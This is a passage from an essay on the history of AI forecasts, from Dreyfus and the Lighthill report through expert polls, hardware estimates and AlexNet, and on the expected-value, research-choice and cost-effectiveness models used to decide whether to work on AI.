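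Some researchers had doubts even then. At the 1961 panel, Minsky bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person if programmed properly. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who admitted he was no expert on computers, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Shannon, who was more sympathetic to AI, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

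### Dreyfus, Lighthill and the AI winters

In a 1965 critique for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI had a recurring pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty. In 1957 a program by Simon and his colleagues Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic textbook. Their chess program came a year later, and Simon announced that reaching his ten-year goals required only a moderate extrapolation from existing programs. In October 1960 the chess program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner. Machine translation followed the same pattern at greater expense, with five US government agencies spending about $16 million on it in ten years. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus quotes, explained that researchers had quickly solved many problems, but these were the simplest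 ones.

This is a good argument for caution about dates, since early progress on the easy part of a problem is a poor guide to the rest. Dreyfus went further, and claimed that programs lacked three abilities that people rely on:

- **Fringe consciousness.** A chess player is dimly aware of the whole board and notices which part deserves attention, while a program has to search through moves.
- **Telling the essential from the accidental.** A person can often see what matters in a problem without working through it by trial and error.
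- **Tolerance of ambiguity.** A listener uses context to understand a sentence without first listing everything it could mean.

He concluded that progress in areas that need these abilities would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", and that the only existing example was the brain.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, wrote a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He accused Dreyfus of concluding that no algorithm existed because he could not imagine one. Papert was right about the logic. Dreyfus had good evidence that the methods of the 1960s were failing, but much less about what no future program could do.

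It is harder to say whether people should have listened to Dreyfus in 1965. Muehlhauser expected to dislike the paper but found its criticisms largely correct, and mostly for the right reasons. He guesses that he would have found it persuasive at the time, though he admits he can't unlearn what happened next. Armstrong and colleagues are also impressed, but think people had good grounds to ignore it, because Dreyfus was an outsider contradicting the experts and such outsiders are usually wrong. But a reader who checked his chess and translation examples would not have needed to rely on his credentials.

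The next major critic, James Lighthill, was also an outsider, but he had influence over funding. In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked Lighthill, a hydrodynamicist, to review AI. He described his survey as a lay person's view of the field after two months of reading and discussion. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) combined it with comments from four other scientists.

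Lighthill divided the field into practical automation, the use of computers to study the brain, and a bridge between the two that consisted largely of building robots and general problem-solving programs. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, he considered the bridge a failure. He expected that within 25 years researchers would abandon it, automation would merge into engineering, and the study of the brain would merge into psychology and neurobiology.

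Lighthill's main technical argument was about the combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possibilities multiplies with each step a program looks ahead. Suppose a chess position allows about 30 moves and a computer can examine a million positions a second. Looking ahead ten moves, five by each player, means examining 30¹⁰ positions, or about 590 trillion, which would take 19 years. Looking ahead eleven would take 560 years. A faster computer barely helps, so the program needs some way to ignore nearly all the possibilities. He observed that programs did this using detailed knowledge of one problem, which made them useless for others.

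John McCarthy replied from Stanford in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. He objected that Lighthill's categories left out AI's main purpose, which was to study problem-solving in general, regardless of the application or how brains do it. If he was right, disappointing robots did not show that the field lacked substance. He also admitted that too many AI papers announced that a program had done something new without explaining how it worked. His reply defended AI well as a science, but did not make success look any closer. In 1977 he told a reporter that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that it would take between five and 500 years.

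Lighthill's survey was one of several causes of the first AI winter. In 1966 an American committee reported that no machine had translated general scientific text or would do so soon, and the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation. A new law then pushed the US military's research agency, which had been funding much AI research, towards projects with a definite military use. After Lighthill's survey, the British government stopped supporting AI at all but two universities. Historians disagree about how severe this winter was. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, called the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept total funding up.

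The second winter followed a boom in expert systems, during which the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Researchers who remembered the 1960s expected a downturn, and at a panel in 1984 they introduced the term "AI winter" to warn what would happen if expectations got too high. Expert systems turned out to be expensive to keep up to date and unreliable outside their narrow fields, and cheaper general-purpose computers destroyed the market for the specialised machines that ran many of them. The collapse revealed a lot about the limits of expert systems, but gave very little evidence about whether another approach would work.

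### What experts expected when someone asked them

The famous forecasts came from people who had chosen to publish one. A poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence gives a better idea of ordinary opinion. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, reported it in 1973. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short post written on behalf of Kaj Sotala, lists when they expected a computer with adult human intelligence:

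| Time from the poll | Number of experts |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 |
| 10 years | 1 |
| 20 years | 16 |
| 50 years | 20 |
| More than 50 years | 26 |

The median of these 63 answers is 50 years. Since the poll took place in 1972, that points to 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The estimate can't be called accurate, because the choices were so coarse that someone who thought 35 years may have picked 50, and people still disagree about whether AI has reached the human level. But it was far better than Simon's or Good's dates. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that these 63 people far outnumber the few other forecasters whose views from before 1980 survive in one large collection. So the typical expert may never have shared the founders' optimism.

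The poll also covered the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that about half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Little is known about how the organisers picked the experts, and they do not seem to have asked how confident the experts were.

Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, used a more careful design. They imagined specific products that AI research might lead to, then asked AI experts when each would be prototyped and when it would go on sale, and whether its uses were possible and desirable. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. Asking about products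 avoids the vagueness of "human-level intelligence", but the answers are less informative about a general thinking machine. Firschein and his colleagues considered machines still far from anything as complex as human thought.

Forecasts did not improve much with time. Armstrong and colleagues examined 257 predictions made from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which gave a date for AI. Leaving out dates after 2100, the experts' predictions varied almost as much as the non-experts', with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years. More than a third of all the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, and predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern.

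They explain this by the lack of feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether the forecast was right, but someone who predicts AI in 20 years finds out too late to learn from the mistake. Muehlhauser looked at a version of the same collection and found that about 70% of the forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The general finding that nobody could reliably predict when AI would arrive seems sound, but the exact percentages could be very different in a broader sample.

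### Turning the question into arithmetic

If expert intuition is unreliable, it makes sense to look for something measurable. Computing power was the obvious candidate because it had grown steadily for decades.

Turing had already made such an estimate in 1950. He guessed that playing his game well would take no more than a billion binary digits of storage, and said he could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people could produce about a billion digits in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He concluded that hardware was not the main obstacle and that someone should find a faster method than writing the whole program by hand. Today's large language models use more than a thousand times the storage he expected.

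Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, compared the brain with the PDP-10, a computer that many AI researchers used. He measured both by how many bits of choice they could make each second:

1. A brain has about 40 billion neurons, each of which can change state 1,000 times a second. That gives 40 × 10⁹ × 1,000 = 4 × 10¹³ bits a second.
2. A PDP-10 manages about 10⁷.
3. The brain is therefore about 4 million times as powerful, which Moravec rounded to a million.
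4. For $10 million, a buyer could get a scientific computer about 100 times as fast as a PDP-10. Matching a brain would take 10,000 of them, at a cost of $100 billion.
5. The price of computing had been falling tenfold every five years, so in 20 years it would fall by a factor of 10,000.
6. A machine with the power of a brain would then cost $10 million in about 1998.

The rounding in the third step hardly matters. Prices were falling so fast that using the full 4 million moves the date by only three years. Such estimates are attractive because even a 1,000-fold error in the figure for the brain changes the answer by only 15 years.

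Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made a similar but more detailed calculation. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal to get 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which he gave as 10¹⁷. He took a lower figure of 10¹⁴ from Moravec's later work on the retina. Engineers knew how to imitate the processing in this part of the eye. If computers kept doubling in speed every 12 to 18 months, the fastest would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

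Both forecasts were right about when hardware would be fast enough, which was all the arithmetic could predict. The fastest supercomputer passed 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2005 and 10¹⁷ by 2018, but neither machine was intelligent. Armstrong and his co-authors separate problems that need "grind", which enough effort and money will predictably solve, from those that need insight. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, since nobody could say when someone would solve it. Estimates based on hardware assume that once the computers exist, creating AI will take only grind.

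Moravec argued from evolution that intelligence could not depend on one incredibly lucky step, because octopuses, birds and mammals had developed it separately. He expected truly smart machines by about 2010. Bostrom thought researchers could learn the brain's methods by studying it, but he was less hopeful about backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network. Backpropagation works backwards from each mistake to find how much every connection contributed to it, then adjusts them all. Bostrom wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", although it turned out to be the method that succeeded.

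### Neural networks as a dead end

AI researchers had disagreed from the start about whether to program intelligence into machines or have machines learn it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart describe two rival schools. One treated the mind as a system for manipulating symbols, took problem-solving as its model of intelligence and relied on logic. The other imitated networks of neurons and relied on learning and statistics.

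The second school at first lost out to its rival. In 1969 Minsky and Papert proved that the simplest neural networks could not learn certain basic distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is switched on. Networks with more layers can do this, but nobody then had a good way to train them, and funding almost disappeared. Backpropagation revived interest in the 1980s, but progress stalled again because networks with many layers were slow and difficult to train, and other methods did as well or better on the small datasets researchers had.

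Most AI researchers considered neural networks a dead end when Sutskever joined Hinton in the early 2000s, according to MIT Technology Review's *Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI’s chief scientist, on his hopes and fears*. Hinton was training tiny models that produced text one character at a time, and Sutskever remembers the results as cool but not very good.

In a Lex Fridman Podcast interview recorded shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, Ilya Sutskever said that neural networks "really did not work on anything", and that it was "pretty rational" for sceptics to conclude they were getting nowhere. Researchers also had no test hard enough to settle the matter, so they could argue about methods indefinitely.

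Sutskever came to think otherwise in about 2010, when James Martens, another student in Toronto, trained a ten-layer network from scratch. A person can recognise an object in about a tenth of a second, and a neuron can fire only about ten times in that period, so the brain must do the job in roughly ten successive steps. Sutskever reasoned that if artificial neurons are at all like real ones, a ten-layer network should be able to do it too, provided it is big enough and has enough examples to learn from.

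The main doubt this argument left was whether anyone had enough computing power to train a network that large. In 2003 researchers could also doubt that networks with many layers would learn at all, but that question had been answered by the time Sutskever describes. He was also speaking after his method had succeeded, and people in that position tend to remember their reasoning as tidier than it was.

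Krizhevsky then wrote very fast code for training image-recognition networks on graphics processors, the chips that draw images in video games. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes AlexNet, a network with 650,000 neurons that learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards. In the contest, each program had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

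Such a large gap on a hard public test convinced many computer vision researchers who had been openly sceptical through decades of argument. It showed that neural networks, an old method, had been short of data and computing power, both of which money could buy. It didn't show that they could reason or hold a conversation. In the terms that Armstrong and his co-authors use, a problem that had seemed to need insight now looked much more like one that needed grind.

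### The forecasts scored

By 2026 most forecasters were making the opposite mistake from Simon's. In October the writer Benjamin Todd published *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the public did worst, expecting far too little progress. AI experts also expected too little, though by a smaller margin, and only the leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd calculates that they had passed $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he also underestimated AI's progress on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. He had predicted a score of 32% by the end of the year, and AI had reached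 94% by September.

These results cover only eighteen months of unusually fast progress, so they do not show that AI forecasts are usually too cautious. They fit better with the finding by Armstrong and his colleagues that people are bad at predicting the timing of AI, whether they guess too early or too late.

The following month, Alpöge worked with Claude to find a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which answers Lovelace's objection far better than the triangle proof did. Mathematicians had failed to find a proof since 1859, so nobody could simply have programmed it in. Together with the results of Turing's game, the proof largely refutes the view that machines cannot do the work of thinking, although it has no bearing on whether they feel anything. Those who called machine intelligence impossible also had the weakest case at the time, because they needed a reason to believe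 that no program could ever achieve it, and Turing had answered the main ones by 1950.

Doubts about timing were much more reasonable. Simon, Good, McCarthy and Minsky had all died by early 2016, before machines could do most of what they had predicted. Anyone who told them in 1960 that they would not live to see a general thinking machine was right. The same warning would have been wrong for Sutskever, who met Hinton in 2003, nine years before AlexNet, but nobody at the time could reliably tell that his generation would be luckier. The hardware estimates came closest to a reliable forecast, but they depended on someone finding the right program.

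Dreyfus was right that hand-written rules would not lead to general intelligence, but wrong to think that general intelligence required a different sort of computer. Ordinary digital machines can simulate networks of neurons well enough. The researchers who gave up on neural networks were judging them by results, which is usually a good policy, but they wrongly assumed that large networks would have the same limits as small ones. Nobody had the computing power to test that assumption until about 2010.

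## Weighing the size of the effect against the chance of success

Before about 2010, anyone who chose AI for its possible effects on society was making a bet at unknown odds. It could still have been a good bet. But the expected value of a whole field isn't enough to go on, because a person choosing a career adds only one researcher to it. So the calculation needs a third number:

value of success × chance of success × one person's share in it

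People who made the case for AI talked mostly about how large its effect would be. I. J. Good was unusual in also estimating what an ultraintelligent machine would cost.

### Good's price

In his 1962 essay, Good gave a dollar cost alongside his guess of 1978 and added that the machine would be "cheap at the price". He based the cost on the number of parts in the brain. The human cerebral cortex has about 10 billion neurons, and he supposed that each had perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches that receive signals, for a total of a trillion. But he expected electronic parts to work about a million times as fast as neurons, so he admitted he might have set the cost too high.

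At an assumed price of one dollar per part, a machine with one part for every dendrite would cost $1 trillion. If each part were fast enough to do the work of a million dendrites in turn, the machine would cost $1 million.

Whether either price is worth paying depends on what else the money could buy. *Scientists in silico?* (2017) quotes Bertram Bowden, an early British computer salesman, who saw no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence when the usual method of making human brains was easier. Bowden was joking, but a trillion-dollar machine equal to one scientist would indeed be a terrible purchase. Good's case depended on more capable machines, the baby Newton and its successors, which he expected to make giant strides in medicine every month. If machine intelligence had a ceiling, he would turn instead to breeding men and women of exceptional genius. One of the book's editors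 cautioned that some problems, such as those in psychical research, might take even an excellent AI a very long time.

A project breaks even when its chance of success equals its cost divided by its value if it succeeds. If the machine would be worth 1,000 times its cost, any chance above 0.1% is enough. Good thought the chance was far higher. In 1962 he called it "odds on", meaning more likely than not, that machine intelligence has no ceiling. Three years later he wrote that people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). These are separate claims, because machine intelligence could have no ceiling and still take 200 years to build. But he put the chance of each above one half, so he didn't see himself as arguing for something unlikely.

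He also thought that failure would still be worth something. Even if machines never got beyond modest intelligence and an immense memory, he thought they would almost certainly transform scientific research and trading. Search engines and computerised share trading had largely proved him right by the early 2000s, when general AI still looked remote. The chance of partial success makes the bet much safer. With invented numbers, a 2% chance of a general machine worth 1,000 adds 20 to the expected value, and a 50% chance of a lesser machine worth 10 adds 5, which remains even if the general machine turns out to be impossible.

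Good argued in 1970 that even a small chance of having the machine soon deserved attention. But he was only asking people to discuss safeguards and start an association, which would take little of their time. A career takes forty years, so choosing one on this basis requires either a better chance of success or a larger share in it.

### Two invented fields

The numbers in this example are invented. Field A is a large, mature branch of engineering, and field B is small and has a very ambitious goal.

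| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Value of success | 1 | 1,000 |
| Researchers | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected value of the whole field | 0.5 | 20 |
| Expected value per researcher | 0.000005 | 0.02 |

Field B's expected effect is 4,000 times the other field's. The two would be equal only if B's chance of success fell from 1 in 50 to 1 in 200,000, so someone who accepts the other numbers hardly needs to ask whether B's goal is feasible.

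This conclusion should arouse suspicion, even though surviving a large error in one input is usually a good sign. It rests on the 1,000, which nobody has measured either. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes Julius Lukasiewicz, who in 1974 thought it unlikely that a merely intelligent person could predict what an ultraintelligent machine would do to the world. An enthusiast who loses an argument about feasibility can always claim that success would be even more valuable. By the same arithmetic, people should work on antigravity or telepathy, since either would be worth a great deal and has very few researchers.

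The inputs also depend on one another. A field may be small because informed people have examined it and decided it won't work. In that case its small size is evidence of a low chance of success, and it is a mistake to count it purely as an advantage. Value and feasibility can be linked too. In 1985 the easiest machines to build were expert systems, and nobody would have given one a value of 1,000.

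Another problem is that dividing by the number of researchers gives each person an average share. Someone choosing a field needs to know their marginal contribution, which is how much their joining would raise the chance of success. Suppose doubling field B to 2,000 researchers would raise its chance from 2% to 2.2%. Each newcomer would add an average of 0.000002 to the chance. Multiplied by 1,000, that is 0.002, a tenth of the figure in the table. If B can't make progress until computers get faster, newcomers may add almost nothing until then. This was a real possibility for neural networks, which had to wait for enough computing power.

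### Hamming's reasonable attack

Scientists' own advice about choosing problems gave feasibility much more weight. In *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 2008), the transcript of a talk given in March 1986, Richard Hamming asked why so few scientists make significant contributions. Hamming was a mathematician who had retired from Bell Labs, the research laboratories of the American telephone company AT&T, and he was speaking to about 200 people at Bellcore, another telephone research company.

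Hamming's answer was partly that most scientists avoid important problems. Newport explains in *You and Your Research*, a summary of the talk, that Hamming considered a problem important only if solving it would have a clear impact and the scientist had a "reasonable attack", a plausible way to start. Hamming gave time travel, teleportation and antigravity as examples of problems that would each change the world but weren't important, because nobody had an attack.

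In the expected-value calculation, an enormous effect can make up for a tiny chance of success. But Hamming excludes any problem that has no attack, meaning a way to begin solving it, no matter how large the effect would be. That rules out antigravity, and it would rule out field B if its researchers had no idea how to begin.

It is hard to judge whether an attack on a problem is reasonable. Theorem-proving programs looked like a reasonable attack on general intelligence in 1957 but weren't. Neural networks were one in 2003, though most AI researchers considered them a dead end. Hamming's rule works better for choosing a problem within a field than for choosing the field. In 2010, nobody had a convincing plan for building a machine that could do every kind of intellectual work, but James Martens and Sutskever had a way to train networks with more layers.

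Hamming also had advice about important problems that no one yet knows how to attack. He thought great scientists keep 10 to 20 of them in mind and drop everything else when they come across an idea that bears on one. A chemist or physicist could have treated AI this way for decades with almost no effort. But they would have joined the field late, and it may take someone already working in it to notice that a way to attack the problem has appeared.

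### Alon's plot

The biologist Uri Alon, in *How to Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (2009), suggested plotting problems on a graph by how easy and how interesting they are. A problem can be discarded if another is both easier and more interesting. The remaining problems form a curve, along which the more interesting problems are also harder.

In the invented example, fields A and B would both stay on the graph, because A is easier and B is more interesting. Alon thought the right place on the curve depends on the stage of a person's career, not on the product of the two measures. New graduate students need something easy enough to finish, since early success gives them confidence, while someone starting a laboratory has years ahead and can take on a harder problem. A student drawn to AI could follow this advice by choosing a small, solvable problem in the field and leaving the general machine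 for later.

Alon's idea of interest is quite different from impact on society, though. He suggested that people find out what really interests them by asking which problem they would work on if they were the only person on Earth. They would then have no society to affect, but could be just as curious about how intelligence works.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, kept the multiplication but changed what goes into it. Its usual method for comparing problems has three factors:

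- **Scale:** how much good it would do to solve the problem.
- **Tractability:** how much closer to a solution a given percentage increase in effort would bring it.
- **Neglectedness:** how large a percentage increase one more person or dollar represents.

The product of these factors is the good that one more person or dollar does. One more researcher increases the workforce of field A by 0.001% and that of field B by 0.1%, so B is 100 times as neglected. But tractability now has to be estimated separately. If extra effort would bring B no closer to success, the product is zero, even if B has a fair chance of eventually succeeding for other reasons, such as faster computers.

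This improves on dividing by headcount, but the factors can still mislead people. If a field is neglected because it is hopeless, someone has to notice that and lower the tractability estimate to match. For a machine that nobody knows how to build, that estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked on this gap for problems such as fusion power, where nobody knows how much work a solution will take. In *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (2014), he asks how much money society should put into fusion or medical research, and how a donor should compare research with more direct ways of helping. He thought much of the method would also apply to other one-off projects of unknown difficulty, perhaps including political lobbying.

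Cotton-Barratt's *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) derives a formula for the expected benefit of each extra dollar of research. The formula resembles the three-factor method and gives tractability a mathematical meaning. A simple version of the argument assumes that we don't know even roughly how much work a problem needs. It might need twice as much as people have already done, or ten times, or a thousand times, so it is reasonable to give each doubling of the total work the same chance of being the one that solves it.

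The formula uses these quantities:

- z is the total work done so far.
- R is the work done each year at present.
- B is the benefit of having the solution for one year.
- p is the chance of success by the time the total reaches some larger amount, y.

If every doubling has the same chance, the chance that a small amount of extra work, dx, brings success when the total is x must be k dx/x, where k is a constant. Adding this up from z to y gives p:

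p = k × ln(y/z), so k = p/ln(y/z)

Suppose someone does one extra unit of work today. The field will then reach the total needed for success slightly sooner, whatever that total is. If the field is doing Rₜ units a year when it succeeds, success comes 1/Rₜ years earlier, which is worth B/Rₜ. The chance of succeeding in a short period dt around that time is kRₜ dt/x. Multiplying these gives kB dt/x, because the Rₜ terms cancel.

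The last step is to add this up over all future years. If the total work grows at a steady rate g, then x = z × e^(gt), and the sum is kB/(gz). But gz is simply the amount of work the field does in a year now, which is R. So:

expected benefit of one extra unit of work = kB/R = B × p/ln(y/z) × 1/R

Here B is scale, p/ln(y/z) is tractability and 1/R is neglectedness.

We can apply the formula to AI using invented numbers for the early 2000s. Researchers have done 100,000 years of work in total and are now adding 5,000 a year, so the total is growing by 5% annually. Someone thinks there is a 20% chance of success before the total reaches a million years.

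1. k = 0.2/ln(10) ≈ 0.087
2. k/R = 0.087/5,000 ≈ 0.000017 years

One extra year of a researcher's time brings AI forward by an average of about nine minutes. If having AI is worth $1 trillion a year, those nine minutes are worth about $17 million. A 40-year career would bring it forward by less than six hours, because each year of work counts for less as the field grows. If the 20% figure were 2% instead, the extra year would bring AI forward by only 55 seconds.

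As in the two-field example, the result of this formula is proportional to the chance of success. But here that means the chance that AI will arrive before researchers have done ten times as much work as they have so far, which is more definite than the chance that it will ever arrive. It is also easier to estimate, because people can look at how often other ambitious problems were solved after a tenfold increase in effort.

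With these numbers, the field in the model has about a 4% chance of succeeding in the next ten years, so a decade of disappointment should change hardly anyone's mind. This suggests that the AI winters were weaker evidence against AI than many people took them to be.

The model's main weakness for AI is its assumption that researchers' work decides when success comes. Neural networks also needed graphics chips, which companies were developing for video games anyway. If progress partly depended on those chips, an extra researcher in 2003 may have brought AI forward by much less than nine minutes. Medical research fits the model better. Giving What We Can, a charity where Cotton-Barratt was director of research, used medical research to test whether his framework gave useful results. Cotton-Barratt reported in *Project overview* (2015) that research into neglected diseases appeared highly cost-effective,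 particularly when well targeted.

### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

None of these methods rules out a bet that appeals only because the prize is so large. In *The Great AI Swindle*, Evans (2015) attacked the argument for one such bet, that people should put some effort into preventing an AI catastrophe even if its probability is very low. He agreed that superintelligent machines might be dangerous, but thought that many other risks this century were more pressing and more probable.

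Yudkowsky named the general problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. In Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with a much larger sum. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger asks how likely Pascal thinks he is to keep the promise, then raises the reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet. He can do this however small a chance Pascal gives him.

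One reply is that bigger promises deserve less belief. Suppose Pascal thinks the mugger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of keeping a promise of 1,000 coins, which makes the promise worth 0.1 coins. If he thinks the chance for a million coins is only 1 in 10 billion, that promise is worth 0.0001 coins, so the larger offer is worth less to him. Similarly, an argument that AI will have a larger effect should include some evidence, such as a mechanism, and shouldn't assume that the probability stays the same.

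Another possible rule is to ignore chances below some cut-off, but this can miss small risks that add up. A driver who ignores a 1 in 10 million chance of a fatal crash on each trip would face a total risk of about 1% over 100,000 trips.

AI was also probably never a case of Pascal's mugging. Good put the chance above one half, and the typical expert in Michie's 1972 poll expected a machine with adult human intelligence within about fifty years. The chance that any one researcher would make the difference was tiny, but that is true of most things people do in large groups, such as voting. A million people who hand their wallets to muggers will probably all end up poorer, but if they each make a small contribution to something that has a fair chance of happening, their efforts add up to something substantial.

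People may still reasonably dislike long odds. The unsettled problems listed in *Open Questions in Cost-Effectiveness Modeling* include how to allow for different attitudes to risk and how a cautious donor should spread money across projects. A funder who backs 100 independent projects, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance that at least one works. A researcher can't spread the risk this way because they have only one career.

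This can make the best choice for a research community different from the best choice for each of its members, as the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 researchers would have a 60% chance of success if they all used the most promising method. If ten of them switched to an unpopular method with a 10% chance, and the first method's chance fell only to 59%, the chance that at least one method worked would rise to 63%. The ten would be worse off if they mainly wanted to have picked the method that worked, but someone who only cares whether AI gets built has a reason to join them.

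### Estimates that win because they are wrong

Someone who compares many fields and picks the one with the highest estimated value will tend to have overestimated it, even if nobody is biased. The decision theorists James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. If 20 fields are equally good and the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the highest estimate will typically be about 70 times too high.

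The usual correction is to pull surprising estimates back towards what is normal, and to pull harder when the estimate is less reliable. Take field B's 4,000-to-1 advantage. Suppose that real differences between fields are typically around a factor of 10, while estimates of those differences are typically off by a factor of 100. On a logarithmic scale these spreads are 1 and 2, and if both follow a bell curve, the estimate should get a weight of:

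1²/(1² + 2²) = 1/5

The corrected advantage is 4,000 to the power 1/5, or about 5 to 1.

Field B still comes out ahead, but its lead is now small enough for other factors to outweigh it. Someone who would be ten times as productive in field A, because of talent or because they enjoy it more, should choose A. With the uncorrected figure, talent would hardly have mattered.

Karnofsky argued for a correction like this in 2011, five years before he wrote in favour of accepting a high risk of failure for a very large payoff. The two positions are compatible, since a correction shrinks a large estimate without reducing it to nothing. How much it should shrink depends on how often exceptional cases occur. Anyone who uses the bell curve has nearly ruled out in advance a field thousands of times better than normal. The steam engine and electricity suggest that such cases occur, although people who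 have just thought of an exciting idea tend to overestimate how often.

### When success might be bad

All of this has treated success as good. If it might be a disaster, the calculation needs another number, q, the chance that success goes well:

expected value = p × (q × gain − (1 − q) × loss)

If p is 0.02, as in field B, and the gain and the loss are both 1,000, the result is +4 when q is 0.6 and −4 when q is 0.4. The larger the stakes, the more it matters whether q is above or below 0.5, and nobody in 1965 or 2003 had a good way to estimate q. Saying that the effects would be enormous doesn't show whether the result is positive, because it makes both the gain and the loss bigger.

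Good expected side effects even if things went well. In 1962 he predicted that the machines would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and unemployment by designing efficient robots. He thought the machines would have to make up for these problems by suggesting useful political and economic measures.

The size of the loss also depends on what people value. In 1970 Good imagined a world in which machines that were not conscious had replaced people. He called this a zombie world and gave it a value of zero, since there would be nobody there to care. He thought societies in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury had a negative value, which made the zombie world preferable. Someone who values the present world at 1,000 would lose 1,000 if the zombies replaced it, but someone who values it at zero would lose nothing. With no loss, a q of 0.4 gives +8 instead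 of −4, even though both people agree about every fact.

A researcher can also try to change q. In the example where q is 0.6, raising p by 0.1 percentage points adds 0.2 to the expected value, whatever p is. Raising q by the same amount adds 2p, which is only 0.04 when p is 0.02. Once p is above 10%, raising q adds more, so it is better to work on making AI go well than on making it arrive. People who thought AI very unlikely therefore had some reason to leave safety for later, and the case for safety research should have grown stronger as AI started to work. This assumes that p and q are equally easy to raise, which may not be true. It also assumes that q is above one half. For anyone who thinks q is lower than that, raising p does harm.

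The economist Charles Jones has applied standard economics to how much society should spend on reducing the existential risk from AI, though the question at first seemed to him too open-ended for that. A simple version uses the value of roughly $10 million that American regulators put on preventing a death. By that standard, removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's income for most of them. How much to spend also depends on how far the spending would reduce the risk, so feasibility matters as much here as it does in building AI. If spending $1,000 a person would cut the risk from 1% to 0.99%, the benefit is also $1,000 and the programme only breaks even.

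### Trying a field and leaving

So far we have treated the choice of a field as permanent. In practice people can spend a few years in a field and then leave, which makes a long shot a considerably better bet.

Suppose someone has a 40-year career. A safe field gives 1 unit of value a year, or 40 in total. AI gives 10 units a year if it turns out to work, which has a 5% chance, and nothing if it doesn't. The expected values are:

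- Staying in the safe field: 40
- Committing to AI for life: 0.05 × 400 = 20
- Trying AI for two years and leaving if it doesn't work: 0.05 × 400 + 0.95 × 38 = 56.1

Committing to AI for life makes sense only if its chance of success is above 10%. Trying it for two years makes sense at anything above about 0.6%, because a researcher would lose two years to failure instead of forty. The loss is smaller if the skills are useful elsewhere, as programming and statistics were. Being able to leave is probably the best answer to the worry that nobody could estimate the odds, because it means a researcher doesn't need to know them very accurately.

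The value of trying depends on learning something in those two years. Dreyfus had shown that early success in AI was a poor guide to later progress. If half of hopeless approaches look promising enough to keep people in the field for life, the value of trying falls to about 38, slightly less than that of the safe field. People also become attached to their work and may read weak results as a reason to stay.

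A researcher can also give up too early. If AI needs an unknown amount of work, two years without a breakthrough are almost no evidence that it will fail, so a newcomer has to judge by smaller signs, such as whether a method keeps improving with more data and computing power. For neural networks, that sign was hard to see before about 2010. A student who left after trying them for two years in the 1990s would have been following a sensible rule, but might have given up on the right method.

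## How particular researchers chose

Few people have chosen a research field by anything like these calculations. The game programmer John Carmack came close in November 2019, when he announced that he was going to work on AGI. He wrote that AGI was possible and "enormously valuable", and that he had "a non-negligible chance of making a difference there" (reproduced in Willison, 2019). He considered the chance of success, its value and his own share in it, but didn't put a number on any of them. He called this a Pascal's-mugging sort of logic, though the comparison doesn't really fit, because the victim in Pascal's mugging thinks the chance is negligible.

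By 2019 neural networks had been succeeding for seven years. People who chose the field earlier had much less evidence that it would work, and most of them explained their choice only decades later. Several had seriously considered physics.

### Minsky's three problems

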